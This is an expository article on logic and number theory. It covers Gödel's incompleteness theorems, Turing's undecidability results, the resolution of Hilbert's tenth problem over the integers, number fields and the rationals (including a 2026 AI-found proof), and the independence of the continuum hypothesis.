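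Checking a proof is mechanical, and under this coding it becomes a calculation. Gödel used a series of 45 definitions, starting with divisibility, to construct an arithmetical relation that holds between x and y exactly when x is the number of a proof of formula number y. A statement about which formulas have proofs then becomes a statement about whole numbers, which the system can express.

He then constructed a sentence G that refers to itself. Let A(y) be the one-variable formula "no number codes a proof of the formula obtained by putting y for the variable in formula number y". Like every formula, A(y) has a number, say a. Putting a for y in A(y) gives G, which says "no number codes a proof of the formula obtained by putting a for the variable in formula number a". Formula number a is A(y), and putting a for its variable gives G. So G is true exactly when G has no proof.

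If G had a proof, some number n would code it, and the system could also prove, by calculation, that n codes it. That result contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of G, and G is true.

If the negation of G had a proof, "some number codes a proof of G" would be a theorem. Since G has no proof, the system would also contain, for each number, a proof that this number does not code one. This would not be a contradiction, because none of these theorems is the negation of another. Gödel therefore had to assume that this never happens in his system, which is slightly stronger than assuming consistency. J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough if G is replaced by a more complicated sentence.

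In this terminology G is independent of the axioms, although Gödel's title calls it "undecidable". Adding G as a new axiom does not complete the system, because the enlarged system has an independent sentence of its own. The argument works for any consistent system that includes basic facts about addition and multiplication and whose axioms an algorithm can recognise. The last condition is essential, because taking every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom gives a complete system, but no algorithm can recognise its axioms.

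### The second theorem and its conditions

The second theorem concerns the statement Hilbert wanted to prove. Let Con be the formula "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1". The argument above shows that if the system is consistent, then G has no proof. That argument uses only elementary reasoning about numbers. Detlefsen (1998) explains in *Gödel's theorems* that it can be carried out inside the system, which gives a formal proof of "if Con, then G". A proof of Con would therefore give a proof of G. A consistent system has no proof of G, so it has no proof of Con either.

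To formalise the argument, the system's definition of "provable" has to behave properly. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, lists the three usual conditions:

- If a formula has a proof, then the statement that it is provable also has a proof.
- The system contains a proof that if "A implies B" and A are both provable, then B is provable.
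- The system contains a proof that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

Without such conditions the theorem would be easy to evade. In Grobner's example, a formula counts as "provable" if it has a proof and is not 0 = 1. Consistency is then trivial to prove, but the definition violates the second condition.

A system's proof of its own consistency would be no reassurance, since an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including its own consistency. The theorem damaged Hilbert's plan because the finitary methods he wanted to use were supposed to be a small, safe part of mathematics, and if the whole system cannot prove Con, no part of it can. Von Neumann proved the theorem independently within weeks of hearing Gödel speak in Königsberg and wrote to Gödel, who already had the result. Gödel's paper only sketched the proof and promised a sequel that never appeared.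 The detailed proof appeared in a book by Hilbert and Paul Bernays.

### Defining an algorithm

Gödel's theorems left the decision problem open. Proving that no algorithm could solve it required a general definition of "algorithm", one that covered every possible procedure. A positive answer would not have needed such a definition, because people can recognise a working procedure when they see one. Euclid's rules had long fixed what counted as a ruler-and-compass construction, but in 1928 there were no such rules for calculation.

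Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each supplied a definition in 1936. Church used a notation for functions called the lambda calculus. In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Turing started from a person calculating on squared paper and reduced the activity to its simplest steps. A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one sign from a finite list. The machine reads one square at a time and is in one of finitely many states. For each state and what the square holds, a finite table either tells the machine to halt or gives what to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next.

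A Turing machine needs only one state to add 1 to a number written as a row of strokes. Starting on the first stroke, the machine moves right whenever it reads a stroke, and when it reaches a blank it writes a stroke and halts. If its table has it move right on blanks too, it runs for ever.

The claim that Turing machines can carry out every algorithm is a thesis and cannot be a theorem, because it equates an informal idea with an exact one. The evidence for it is strong. Church's definition, Turing's and all the serious later proposals turned out to allow exactly the same calculations. Church's definition had not persuaded Gödel, but he accepted Turing's.

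### The halting problem and the decision problem

The halting problem is to decide, for any machine and any starting tape, whether the machine will ever halt. Turing's paper used closely related questions, such as whether a machine ever prints a given symbol. A machine's table is a finite text, so a machine can read another machine's table, or its own, from its tape as input.

Suppose a machine H solved the halting problem. We could then build a machine D that takes the table of any machine M and uses H to find out whether M halts when given its own table. D loops forever if H's answer is yes and halts if it is no. When D is given its own table, H's answer is about D itself, and D does the opposite. H is therefore wrong about D, so no such H exists.

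This is called a diagonal argument. It can be pictured as a grid with a row for each machine and a column for each machine's table as input, where each cell records whether that machine halts on that input. D does the opposite of what the diagonal records, so it differs from every row in at least one place and cannot be in the grid, which contradicts the assumption that the grid contains every machine.

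The decision problem is proved unsolvable by reduction, which means showing that a solution to it would also solve the halting problem. For any machine and starting tape, one can write a first-order formula that says "if these premises, then this conclusion". The premises describe the starting tape, the order of the squares and of the moments in time, and each line of the machine's table. One premise might be "if the machine reads a stroke in state 1 at some moment, then at the next moment it is in state 1, one square to the right, and the tape is unchanged". The conclusion is that the machine has halted at some moment.

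If the machine halts, the premises imply each step of its run and therefore the conclusion, so the formula is valid. If it never halts, its endless run makes all the premises true and the conclusion false, so the formula is not valid. An algorithm for validity could therefore decide whether any given machine halts, which no algorithm can do. Church had reached the same result slightly earlier by a different method.

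Turing's result gives a second proof of incompleteness. If an axiom system whose theorems are all true contained, for every machine, a proof either that the machine halts or that it does not, anyone could settle any halting question by listing all possible proofs until the right one turned up. Turing showed that no general method can do this. So for every axiom system whose theorems are all true, some machine never halts but the system contains no proof that it never halts.

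### No algorithm for all cases, and no answer in one case

A single question is never undecidable in this sense. For any one machine, either "print yes" or "print no" is an algorithm that gives the correct answer, and the only difficulty is knowing which. For example, a program could search the whole numbers for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and halt if it found one. Whether it halts is an instance of the halting problem, and the proof of the theorem showed that it does not. Turing's argument does not imply that there is any particular instance that a person or machine cannot settle.

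A positive answer to either the halting problem or the decision problem can be confirmed mechanically. Running a machine that halts will eventually show that it halts, and a systematic search will eventually find a proof of any valid formula. If the machine never halts or the formula is not valid, the run or search goes on forever, and no algorithm can always tell whether to keep waiting.

The theorem also depends on the tape being endless. A machine with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many configurations, so it must either halt or repeat one, and if it repeats one, it will loop for ever. In principle, we can therefore decide whether it halts by running it until one of these happens, but this is seldom practical because even 300 bits of memory have about 10⁹⁰ configurations.

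Substantial parts of mathematics are decidable. Mojżesz Presburger published an algorithm in 1930 that settles every statement about whole numbers that involves addition but not multiplication. Alfred Tarski found one for the real numbers with both operations, which also covers elementary geometry. Both algorithms remove "there is" and "for every" one at a time. For instance, "there is a real number x with x² + bx + c = 0" is true exactly when b² − 4c is at least 0, and the second statement no longer mentions x. No such algorithm exists for whole numbers with both operations, even for deciding only whether equations have solutions, which was Hilbert's tenth problem.

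A decidable theory can still be intractable. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that for any algorithm that decides Presburger's arithmetic, the running time on the worst statements grows at least doubly exponentially with their length. Yet software routinely settles many practical questions in such theories, and also many from undecidable classes. Engineers use such programs to check chip designs, and Microsoft has used one to prove that routines in its device drivers always finish. In 1996 William McCune's theorem prover settled an instance of the decision problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since Herbert Robbins posed it in the 1930s, a conjecture about the axioms of Boolean algebra.

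### Consistency proofs after Gödel

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic combines basic rules for calculation with induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it. Gentzen assigned a rank to every formal proof and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another such proof of lower rank. If the ranks were whole numbers, they could not keep falling forever, so there could be no proof of a contradiction.

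Whole numbers were not enough for Gentzen's ranks, so he used the ordinals, which continue the counting sequence past all the whole numbers. First comes ω, then ω + 1, and later ω × 2, ω², ω^ω and so on. The ordinal ε₀ is the first one larger than every finite tower of ω's, such as ω^ω^ω. Any descent from an infinite ordinal still ends after finitely many steps. The first step down from ω, for instance, reaches a whole number, from which only finitely many steps remain. Peano arithmetic can prove this principle for each fixed ordinal below ε₀, but not for all of them together. Gentzen's proof uses the principle for all of them together, and this is the only step that goes beyond Peano arithmetic, as the second theorem requires some step to do.

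Logicians disagree about how much this achieves. Gentzen called the extra step "indisputable", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the proof uses finite notations for ordinals rather than actual infinite objects. Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, says the consistency proof lets the infinite back in "through a back door". The proof identifies exactly what one must accept beyond finitary reasoning, but someone who seriously doubted Peano arithmetic would have little reason to trust induction up to ε₀.

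Much of Hilbert's aim can be met with weaker systems. Harvey Friedman and Stephen Simpson developed reverse mathematics, which determines the axioms that each standard theorem needs. Many theorems of analysis need only systems whose checkable consequences can be justified by finitary methods. Sieg (1998), in *Proof theory*, reports that most of classical analysis fits into theories that prove nothing about the whole numbers beyond what Peano arithmetic proves. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic (2023)* judges that the programme's goal has come true "to an astonishing extent".

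### Refuted or narrowed

Saul Kripke notes in *The Collapse of the Hilbert Program (2021)* that most logicians concluded that Hilbert's original programme was hopeless. Gödel and Hilbert did not draw that conclusion. The second theorem shows that a system's consistency cannot be proved using only methods available inside the system. This rules out a finitary proof only if every finitary method is available inside the system, and Hilbert had never defined "finitary". In 1931 Gödel explicitly left open whether some finitary proofs lie outside his system. *The Code of Mathematics (2018)* quotes Hilbert in 1934 as saying that the theorem only means one must use the finitary standpoint "in a sharper way".

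This defence has not held up well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, almost everyone has accepted since about 1934 that the methods Hilbert's school regarded as finitary can all be carried out within Peano arithmetic. The most influential later analysis, by William Tait, identifies them with a much weaker system. On either view, no finitary proof can show that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

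A newer defence, Artemov's *Provability of Consistency* (2026), questions whether Con expresses consistency. Peano arithmetic has unintended models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. Artemov argues that Con also covers these, whereas Hilbert cared only about actual proofs, whose code numbers are ordinary. Artemov gives an explicit procedure that takes any number and produces a proof in Peano arithmetic that this number does not code a proof of 0 = 1. If the number codes a proof, the procedure finds how complex the proof's formulas are, defines truth for formulas up to that complexity, and shows that every line is true while 0 = 1 is not. Peano arithmetic also proves that the procedure always works. Artemov counts the procedure and this proof together as a proof of consistency within the system.

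The mathematics is sound, but it does not achieve what Hilbert wanted. Grobner shows that every sufficiently strong theory trivially has a procedure of this sort. If the given number does not code a contradiction, a calculation proves that it does not, and if it does, the theory proves every statement, so the procedure works even for inconsistent theories. Artemov rules such tricks out by requiring that the procedure come from a genuine informal proof, but then the justification depends entirely on that proof, which uses the full strength of the induction axioms whose safety is in question. Replying to an earlier version of Artemov's argument, Freund objected that Hilbert wanted to justify the checkable theorems of strong systems by weaker means. For a typical theory T weaker than Peano arithmetic, Peano arithmetic proves the formula Con for T, but T does not. Whatever else the formula may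 mean, it is a checkable general statement, so the resources of T cannot justify every such statement that Peano arithmetic proves.

Hilbert's second problem, as he stated it in 1900, asks for a direct proof of consistency and does not mention finitary methods, a restriction he added in the 1920s. Gentzen's proof arguably meets that request for the whole numbers. His successors have extended it to parts of the theory of the real numbers, but the assumptions become harder to defend as the systems grow stronger. The Simons Foundation gives the problem's status as "It's complicated". The decision problem is not disputed in this way, because logicians accepted Turing's definition of an algorithm but never agreed on a definition of "finitary".

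## Hilbert's tenth problem

Hilbert's tenth problem concerns polynomial equations with integer coefficients, such as y² = x³ − 2, in any number of unknowns. Hilbert asked mathematicians to "devise a process" for determining, in finitely many operations, whether any such equation has a solution in integers (the whole numbers, including zero and the negative ones). Koymans and Pagano (2026), in *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings*, treat this as one instance of his hope of mechanising all of mathematics. Hilbert accepted impossibility proofs as solutions, but his request for a process presupposes that one exists.

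As with the halting problem, a search will eventually find a solution if there is one, such as x = 3 and y = 5 in the example, but will run for ever if there is none. Nobody knew whether x³ + y³ + z³ = 33 had a solution until 2019, when Andrew Booker found one in which all three numbers have 16 digits.

### Listable sets and Diophantine sets

Once Turing and Church had defined "algorithm", mathematicians could prove a negative answer. The proof compares two ways of specifying a set of whole numbers. A set is listable if an algorithm can print all its members and nothing else, in any order, running for ever if necessary. A set is Diophantine if some polynomial equation in a letter a and some unknowns has an integer solution exactly when a belongs to the set. For example, a = w² + x² + y² + z² defines the non-negative integers, because each of them is a sum of four squares, as Joseph-Louis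 Lagrange proved.

Every Diophantine set is listable, since a computer can try every combination of values for a and the unknowns and print each value of a for which the equation holds. Around 1950 Martin Davis conjectured the converse, that every listable set is Diophantine. The conjecture was bold because it implies that a polynomial equation can define the primes, the powers of 2, or the code numbers of all the theorems of Peano arithmetic.

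Julia Robinson was working on a narrower question, whether exponentiation is Diophantine. She showed that it is if there is a Diophantine relation between two numbers a and b that grows roughly exponentially. In such a relation, b never exceeds a^a, but for every k some pair has b greater than a^k. Logicians call the assumption that such a relation exists hypothesis J.R., after her initials.

In 1961 Davis, Hilary Putnam and Robinson proved Davis's conjecture for exponential equations, in which unknowns may also appear as exponents. An earlier version of the proof, by Davis and Putnam, had assumed that there are arbitrarily long sequences of evenly spaced primes, which Ben Green and Terence Tao proved only in 2004. Robinson removed the assumption. To prove the full conjecture, someone still had to find a single Diophantine relation of the kind she had described.

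Many doubted that this could work. Koymans and Pagano report scepticism about whether such exotic Diophantine sets exist, and the logician Georg Kreisel gave a specific reason in his review of the 1961 paper. If Davis was right, every polynomial equation could be reduced to one with a fixed degree and a fixed number of unknowns. Kreisel found this implausible only because it was so strange, but it turned out to be true.

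### The missing relation

In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich proved that the relation between n and the n-th Fibonacci number is Diophantine. Each Fibonacci number (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...) after the first two is the sum of the two before it. The numbers grow exponentially, so this relation satisfies Robinson's condition.

Later versions of the proof replace the Fibonacci numbers with solutions of the Pell equation x² − (a² − 1)y² = 1, which make the method easier to follow. For a = 11 the equation is x² − 120y² = 1, and its solutions in positive integers have y = 1, 22, 483, 10,604 and so on, each about 22 times the one before. The equation determines which numbers are in the sequence but does not give the position n of each, which is needed to express exponentiation.

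The last digits, 1, 2, 3 and 4, give the position. In general, the n-th value of y leaves the same remainder as n when divided by a − 1, which the equation y = n + (a − 1)t expresses. The remainder alone determines n only up to multiples of a − 1. The proof removes this ambiguity with a second property. If the square of the m-th value divides the n-th value, then the m-th value divides n. For a = 2 the values are 1, 4, 15, 56, 209, 780, 2,911 and 10,864. The second value is 4, the first value divisible by 4² is the eighth, and 4 divides 8. A polynomial equation can express divisibility between two large values, so it can be used to require that the m-th value divides n.

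Comparing two Pell equations then gives the powers of 2. When a is large, the value at position n + 1 is close to (2a)ⁿ, so replacing a by 2a multiplies it by almost exactly 2ⁿ.

### From listable sets to undecidability

Matiyasevich's result completed the proof that every listable set is Diophantine. Koymans and Pagano derive the negative answer to Hilbert's problem from this with a diagonal argument:

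1. Put all polynomials with integer coefficients in a list. This also gives a list D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on of all the Diophantine sets.
2. Let U be the set of numbers n that belong to Dₙ. A computer can list U by trial and error, so U is Diophantine. There is therefore a polynomial G such that G(n, y₁, …, yₘ) = 0 has an integer solution exactly when n is in U.
3. Suppose Hilbert's process exists. Applying it to this equation for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on would show which numbers are outside U. The set of those numbers would then be listable, hence Diophantine, so it would be Dₖ for some k.
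4. By the definition of U, k is in U exactly when it is in Dₖ. But Dₖ contains exactly the numbers outside U. This is a contradiction, so the process does not exist.

Computer scientists have also checked the proof for the integer case by machine. *Hilbert's Tenth Problem in Coq* gives a verified chain of reductions that passes through a simple model of a computer and ends with polynomial equations.

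The argument uses only equations from G, so no algorithm can decide solvability even for this one family, with its fixed number of unknowns. Matiyasevich later showed that nine unknowns are enough if they range over the non-negative integers. Zhi-Wei Sun showed in *Ten unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the integers* (2026) that ten are enough if they range over all the integers.

The theorem also implies that there is no general way to compute an upper limit on the size of an equation's smallest solution from its coefficients. With such a limit, one could decide whether an equation has a solution by searching up to the limit, which is the kind of process Hilbert wanted. Turing's argument for incompleteness also carries over. For every axiom system it covers, some polynomial equation has no integer solution, but the system contains no proof of this.

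### Equations that algorithms can handle

An equation in one unknown is easy because any nonzero integer solution must divide the last nonzero coefficient, which leaves finitely many candidates to test. An equation of the first degree has an integer solution exactly when the greatest common divisor of the coefficients divides the constant. For example, 6x + 10y = 7 has no integer solution because the greatest common divisor of 6 and 10 is 2, which does not divide 7. Carl Ludwig Siegel found an algorithm in 1972 for equations of degree 2 in any number of unknowns.

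No algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation of degree 4 has an integer solution, because every polynomial equation can be rewritten in that degree. Introducing a new unknown for each product breaks the equation into several equations of degree 2. Moving all the terms of each equation to one side, then squaring these expressions and setting their sum to zero, gives a single equation of degree 4 with the same solutions as the degree 2 equations together.

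In the 1960s, Alan Baker found explicit limits on the size of the solutions for several large classes of equations in two unknowns. One class, which includes the example at the start, is y² = x³ + k, where k is any nonzero integer. His limits were far too large for a direct search, but others have since reduced them enough to solve many equations completely. Koymans and Pagano say that mathematicians widely believe there is an algorithm for all equations in two unknowns.

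### Larger systems of integers

Hilbert asked about ordinary integers, but the same question arises in other number systems, such as the Gaussian integers a + bi, where a and b are integers. The Gaussian integers are an example of a ring of integers. Every number field, meaning a field of finite degree over the rationals, has a ring of integers, which consists of the members of the field that satisfy a polynomial equation with integer coefficients and leading coefficient 1.

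The usual strategy is to show that the ordinary integers are Diophantine in the larger system. Any equation in ordinary integers can then be turned into an equation in the larger system, with extra conditions that force each unknown to be an ordinary integer. An algorithm for the larger system would therefore solve Hilbert's original problem. In 1980, Jan Denef used Pell equations to do this for many rings of integers, but his method required the number field to be totally real, meaning that every number in it and all of that number's conjugates are real.

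For the remaining fields, number theorists turned to elliptic curves, which are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b where the right-hand side has no repeated root. The line through two rational points, or the tangent at one, generally meets the curve in another rational point, which gives a way to add points. On y² = x³ − 2, the tangent at (3, 5) meets the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000). This curve has only two integer points, but repeating the procedure gives infinitely many rational ones. A curve has rank 1 if it has a point P with infinitely many distinct multiples, and every rational point is a multiple of P plus one of finitely many fixed points. The multiples nP can then replace the solutions of Pell's equation.

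Bjorn Poonen showed in 2002 that the strategy works for a number field if some elliptic curve has rank 1 over both the rationals and that field. In *Hilbert's tenth problem via additive combinatorics* (2024), Koymans and Pagano constructed enough suitable curves to prove undecidability for the ring of integers of every number field, and more generally for every infinite ring built from finitely many elements by addition, subtraction and multiplication. Levent Alpöge, Manjul Bhargava, Wei Ho and Ari Shnidman independently proved the result for rings of integers in January 2025, and *Inventiones Mathematicae* published their paper in 2026.

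### Why rational solutions were harder

The rational numbers are not built from finitely many elements in this way, so these theorems do not cover them. Poonen listed the question of rational solutions as open in a 2008 survey. Many of the methods used for integers depend on divisibility, which gives no information about nonzero rationals because each one divides every other.

Robinson had defined the integers inside the rationals in 1949, but her definition mixes "for every" with "there is". A Diophantine definition can use only "there is", because it says that an equation has a solution. Jochen Königsmann later found a definition that uses only "for every". He also showed that no Diophantine definition exists if an unproved conjecture about equations with many rational solutions is true. He called this conjecture "very mild" in *Defining Z in Q*, although the published version describes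 it as a strong variant of the Bombieri–Lang conjecture.

Barry Mazur had made another conjecture that, if true, would rule out a Diophantine definition of the integers. It was that if you plot all the rational solutions of a system of equations as points, and add every point that they approach, the result always has finitely many separate pieces. Such a definition would give a counterexample, because the integers lie apart on the number line and each would need its own piece.

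### The proof of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, found by one of its models, that no algorithm decides whether polynomial equations have rational solutions. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the manuscript has 62 pages and relies on two other new manuscripts from the same release. The proof represents each integer n by the point nP on an elliptic curve whose relevant points are the multiples of a single point P, rather than defining the integers inside the rationals. Each coordinate has the form a + b√2, where a and b are rational, so a pair of rational numbers represents it.

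Adding points adds the integers they stand for, but multiplication is harder to express. The proof uses conditions that make a relation between these integers hold modulo many different primes. A nonzero integer cannot be divisible by different primes whose product is larger than its absolute value, so if the primes are large enough compared with the integers, the relation must hold exactly.

Setting such conditions requires equations in rational numbers that give information about denominators. A later proof uses (1 − c)(s⁴ − c²)(t⁴ − c²) = z², with c given and s, t and z unknown. If this equation has a rational solution, every prime in the denominator of c must occur there an even number of times. To see why, suppose a prime p occurs there k times, with k odd. Then p also occurs k times in the denominator of 1 − c. In s⁴ − c², the exponent of p is a multiple of 4 in the first term and −2k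 in the second. These exponents differ because k is odd, so the exponent of p in the difference is the lower of the two, which is even. The same holds for t⁴ − c². The left side therefore contains p to an odd power and cannot be a square.

The size comparison in OpenAI's approach works only for integers beyond some limit that the proof does not provide. Sun (2026), in *48 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals*, therefore uses a series of rational systems for each integer equation. The system for a number T also excludes all combinations of integers up to T that fail the integer equation. If the integer equation has a solution, so does every system, and if it has none, neither does any system with a large enough T. An algorithm for rational equations could check the systems one by one while a second search looked for an integer solution, and one of the two would eventually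 give the answer. This would solve Hilbert's original problem, which is impossible, so there is no algorithm for rational equations.

Thanases Pheidas had proposed the main ingredients in 2000, namely a curve of rank 1, conditions at individual primes and a test for denominators. Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux (2026), in *Why should ℤ be Diophantine in ℚ?*, show that his plan leads to a fairly short proof, assuming three standard conjectures. OpenAI's model found substitutes for all three. To replace the one about patterns among primes, it used a version of Green and Tao's theorem, which extends the result that Davis and Putnam lacked in the 1950s.

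### Defining the integers after all

Within weeks, mathematicians had also found the Diophantine definition that the two conjectures ruled out. Elliot Glazer released an AI-generated proof on 5 November, and Ashay Burungale followed with a different one, which he then revised with Bhargava. *A Diophantine definition of ℤ in ℚ* (Bhargava and Burungale, 2026) uses the fact that a non-integer fraction with denominator n lies at least 1/n from every integer. Its equations force a fraction q with denominator n into an interval that is shorter than 1/n and also contains an integer, so q must be that integer. Mazur's conjecture and the one Königsmann had assumed are therefore both false.

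*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of OpenAI's repository as of 7 October, includes the manuscript on rational solutions and quotes OpenAI's caution that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". On 19 November, Pasten and Vidaux wrote in *On Hilbert's tenth problem for number fields* (2026) that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet verified the manuscript, but that one could safely take Burungale's proof as complete. His proof does not use the two companion manuscripts, so the negative answer no longer depends on them.

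Sun has since defined the integers with 26 unknowns, down from 221, in *ℤ is diophantine over ℚ with 26 unknowns* (2026), and conjectures that a similar definition exists in every number field. Pasten and Vidaux prove that one does in fields of degree 2 if the abc conjecture holds there. For ordinary integers a and b with no common factor, that conjecture limits how often a, b and a + b can all be built from high powers of primes.

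## The continuum hypothesis

Hilbert's tenth problem was settled with a definite "no", but set theorists still disagree about whether his first problem, which asks how many real numbers there are, has an answer. Georg Cantor proposed an answer, the continuum hypothesis, in 1878, and by 1963 two proofs had established that the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it.

### Countable and uncountable sets

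Two sets have the same size if their members pair off with none left over. By this test there are as many odd numbers as counting numbers, since 1 pairs with 1, 2 with 3, 3 with 5 and so on. An infinite set is countable if its members fit into a single list with a first, second, third and so on. The positive fractions are countable because they can be listed in order of numerator plus denominator.

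In 1873 Cantor proved that the real numbers are uncountable. He later found a simpler proof, the original diagonal argument. Suppose a list contained every real number between 0 and 1, written as an endless decimal. We can then build a new number whose n-th digit is 5, or 6 if the n-th number on the list has a 5 in that place. If the list begins 0.141…, 0.250…, 0.333…, the new number begins 0.565…. The new number differs from the n-th number on the list in the n-th digit, so it is not on the list.

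A similar argument shows that every set has more subsets than members, so there is no largest infinity. Countable infinity is called ℵ₀ (aleph-zero). The next size up, ℵ₁, is the number of ordinals that have only countably many ordinals below them. These include all the ordinals Gentzen used. The sizes after ℵ₁ are ℵ₂, ℵ₃ and so on. Cantor's hypothesis is that no size lies between those of the counting numbers and the reals. Given the usual axioms, this means that there are exactly ℵ₁ real numbers.

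### Gödel's small universe

The usual axioms of set theory are called ZFC, after Ernst Zermelo, Abraham Fraenkel and the axiom of choice. They replaced the informal version that Russell's paradox had shown to be contradictory. One axiom is that two sets are equal if they have the same members, and another is that the subsets of any set themselves form a set. The axiom of choice allows one member to be chosen from each set in a collection, even if this requires infinitely many arbitrary choices at once.

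The axioms imply that sets form in stages. The first stage is empty, and each later stage consists of all the subsets of the one before, so the first few have 0, 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 members. The stages continue through the infinite ordinals. Sets of counting numbers, which can stand for the real numbers, appear just after the finite stages, and sets of real numbers appear one stage later. ZFC requires each stage to include all subsets of the previous one but does little to determine which subsets exist, a gap that Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen both used.

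Gödel, who published his proof between 1938 and 1940, admitted as few subsets as possible. In his constructible universe, L, a new stage contains only those subsets of the previous stage that a formula can define, using sets already present. He proved that all the axioms of ZFC hold in L, and that the continuum hypothesis does too:

1. There are only countably many formulas, so a countable stage leads to another countable stage. Every stage whose number is a countable ordinal is therefore countable.
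2. Every real number in L appears at one of these stages. If a real belongs to some much later stage, one can select a countable part of that stage that contains the real and satisfies the same formulas. Gödel showed that this part is a copy of a countable stage, and that the copying leaves the real unchanged.
3. There are ℵ₁ such stages with at most ℵ₀ reals in each, which makes at most ℵ₁ reals altogether.

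If ZFC refuted the continuum hypothesis, the refutation would also apply inside L, where the hypothesis is true. So ZFC cannot refute it unless ZFC is inconsistent.

### Cohen's added numbers

In 1963 Cohen instead added real numbers, using a method he called forcing. He started with a countable model M, a countable collection of sets in which the axioms hold. M contains no list of all its own reals, so they are uncountable within M, but many reals exist outside M. The difficulty is adding some of them while keeping the axioms true. A badly chosen real might, for instance, encode the fact that M is countable.

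Cohen therefore chose reals with no special features that M could describe. A real can be treated as an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and a finite string as its opening digits. A set of strings is dense if every finite string can be extended to one in the set. For example, the strings that contain 10,001 zeros in a row form a dense set. A sequence is generic if every dense set in M contains some opening part of the sequence. Generic sequences exist because M has only countably many dense sets, so a string can be extended to a member of the first, then of the second, and so on.

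A generic sequence is never in M. For any real r in M, the strings that differ from r somewhere form a dense set, so the generic sequence differs from r. Still, every fact about the enlarged model follows from finitely many of the new digits, and which digits force which facts can be defined within M. Cohen used this to prove that the enlarged model satisfies ZFC.

To make the continuum hypothesis fail, Cohen added ℵ₂ generic reals at once. Each finite condition now specifies finitely many digits of finitely many of them, and the density argument shows that they all differ. The proof must also rule out a new pairing in the enlarged model that makes M's ℵ₂ no bigger than M's ℵ₁. Any collection of mutually incompatible conditions is countable, so M contains a countable list of candidates for each value of a new function. A function defined on ℵ₁ objects therefore has at most ℵ₁ × ℵ₀ = ℵ₁ candidate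 values, too few to cover ℵ₂. The enlarged model satisfies ZFC and has at least ℵ₂ reals, so ZFC cannot prove the continuum hypothesis.

Variations on the method can make the number of reals ℵ₃, ℵ₃₅ or almost any other uncountable size. A few sizes are impossible, such as the first one larger than every ℵₙ with n finite.

### A limit of the axioms

Together, the two proofs show that the continuum hypothesis is independent of ZFC, if ZFC is consistent. The result shows that ZFC cannot settle whether an intermediate set exists, but it does not answer Cantor's question of whether one does. Wantzel's proof, by contrast, showed that the answer to the geometers' question about trisection was "no".

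Independence sometimes reveals the answer. If someone proved that ZFC cannot settle whether a certain polynomial equation has an integer solution, the equation would have none, because a calculation could verify any solution. No calculation could confirm the existence of a set of intermediate size, so the independence of the continuum hypothesis gives no hint about whether it is true.

In 1947, Gödel expected the continuum hypothesis to be independent of the axioms of set theory, though nobody had yet proved it. He argued that if the axioms describe a definite reality, the hypothesis is either true or false in that reality, and independence means that the description is incomplete. He thought the hypothesis was false, and predicted the "discovery of new axioms which will make it possible to disprove Cantor's conjecture".

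### The search for new axioms

The first candidates were large cardinal axioms, which assert that extremely large infinite sets exist. They have settled many questions about definable sets of real numbers that ZFC leaves open, but Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay found that they cannot settle the continuum hypothesis. Forcing can make the hypothesis true or false through a change so small compared with a large cardinal that the cardinal keeps the properties that make it large.

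Forcing axioms refute the continuum hypothesis. For any countably many dense sets, there is a sequence that meets them all, and a forcing axiom extends this guarantee to ℵ₁ dense sets. If the continuum hypothesis were true, there would be only ℵ₁ reals, and so only ℵ₁ dense sets of the form "strings that disagree with r". A sequence meeting all of them would differ from every real number, which is impossible because the sequence is itself a real number. The strongest axiom of this type, Martin's Maximum, dates from the 1980s and covers the widest possible class of forcing methods. It implies that there are exactly ℵ₂ reals.

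In the 1990s Hugh Woodin proposed a rival axiom, pronounced "star", which also implies that there are exactly ℵ₂ real numbers. If enough large cardinals exist, then under this axiom any statement of the form "for every x there is a y" about sets of size at most ℵ₁ is true if forcing can make it true. One such statement is that every collection of ℵ₁ reals leaves out some real. For decades set theorists suspected that the two axioms were incompatible.

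In a paper published in 2021, David Asperó and Ralf Schindler proved that a slightly stronger form of Martin's Maximum implies Woodin's axiom. Their theorem also shows that Woodin's axiom is compatible with all consistent large cardinal axioms, which had been in doubt. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Many Numbers Exist?* (2021), they announced a proof in 2012, withdrew it when Woodin found a mistake, and found the missing step in 2018.

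Many set theorists take the convergence of two separately motivated axioms as a sign of truth. Peter Koellner, who doubts Woodin's axiom, replied that the theorem could count for or against the other axiom, depending on what one thinks of Woodin's. He is right about the logic, since a reason to doubt what an axiom implies is also a reason to doubt the axiom. The two axioms also share a motive, that the universe of sets should be as rich as possible, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated ideas would be.

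At the International Congress of Mathematicians on 24 July 2026, Asperó and Schindler argued that the problem "may have a solution after all", according to Mathematics Münster's *Looking back on ICM 2026* (2026). The written version, *Forcing axioms and the continuum problem* (Asperó and Schindler, 2025), adds an argument against ℵ₃. Many of the natural extensions of forcing axioms to ℵ₂ dense sets, which might have led to ℵ₃, are false. This removes the obvious competitors of the same kind, but it has no force for people who do not want a maximal universe, and Woodin no longer wants one.

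### Woodin's change of mind

Woodin originally argued against the continuum hypothesis on the grounds that a good theory's answers should not change when sets are added by forcing. In 1999 he conjectured that the hypothesis is false in every theory that is compatible with large cardinals and meets this standard for sets of size up to ℵ₁. Dehornoy judged that Woodin's results came very close to proving the conjecture.

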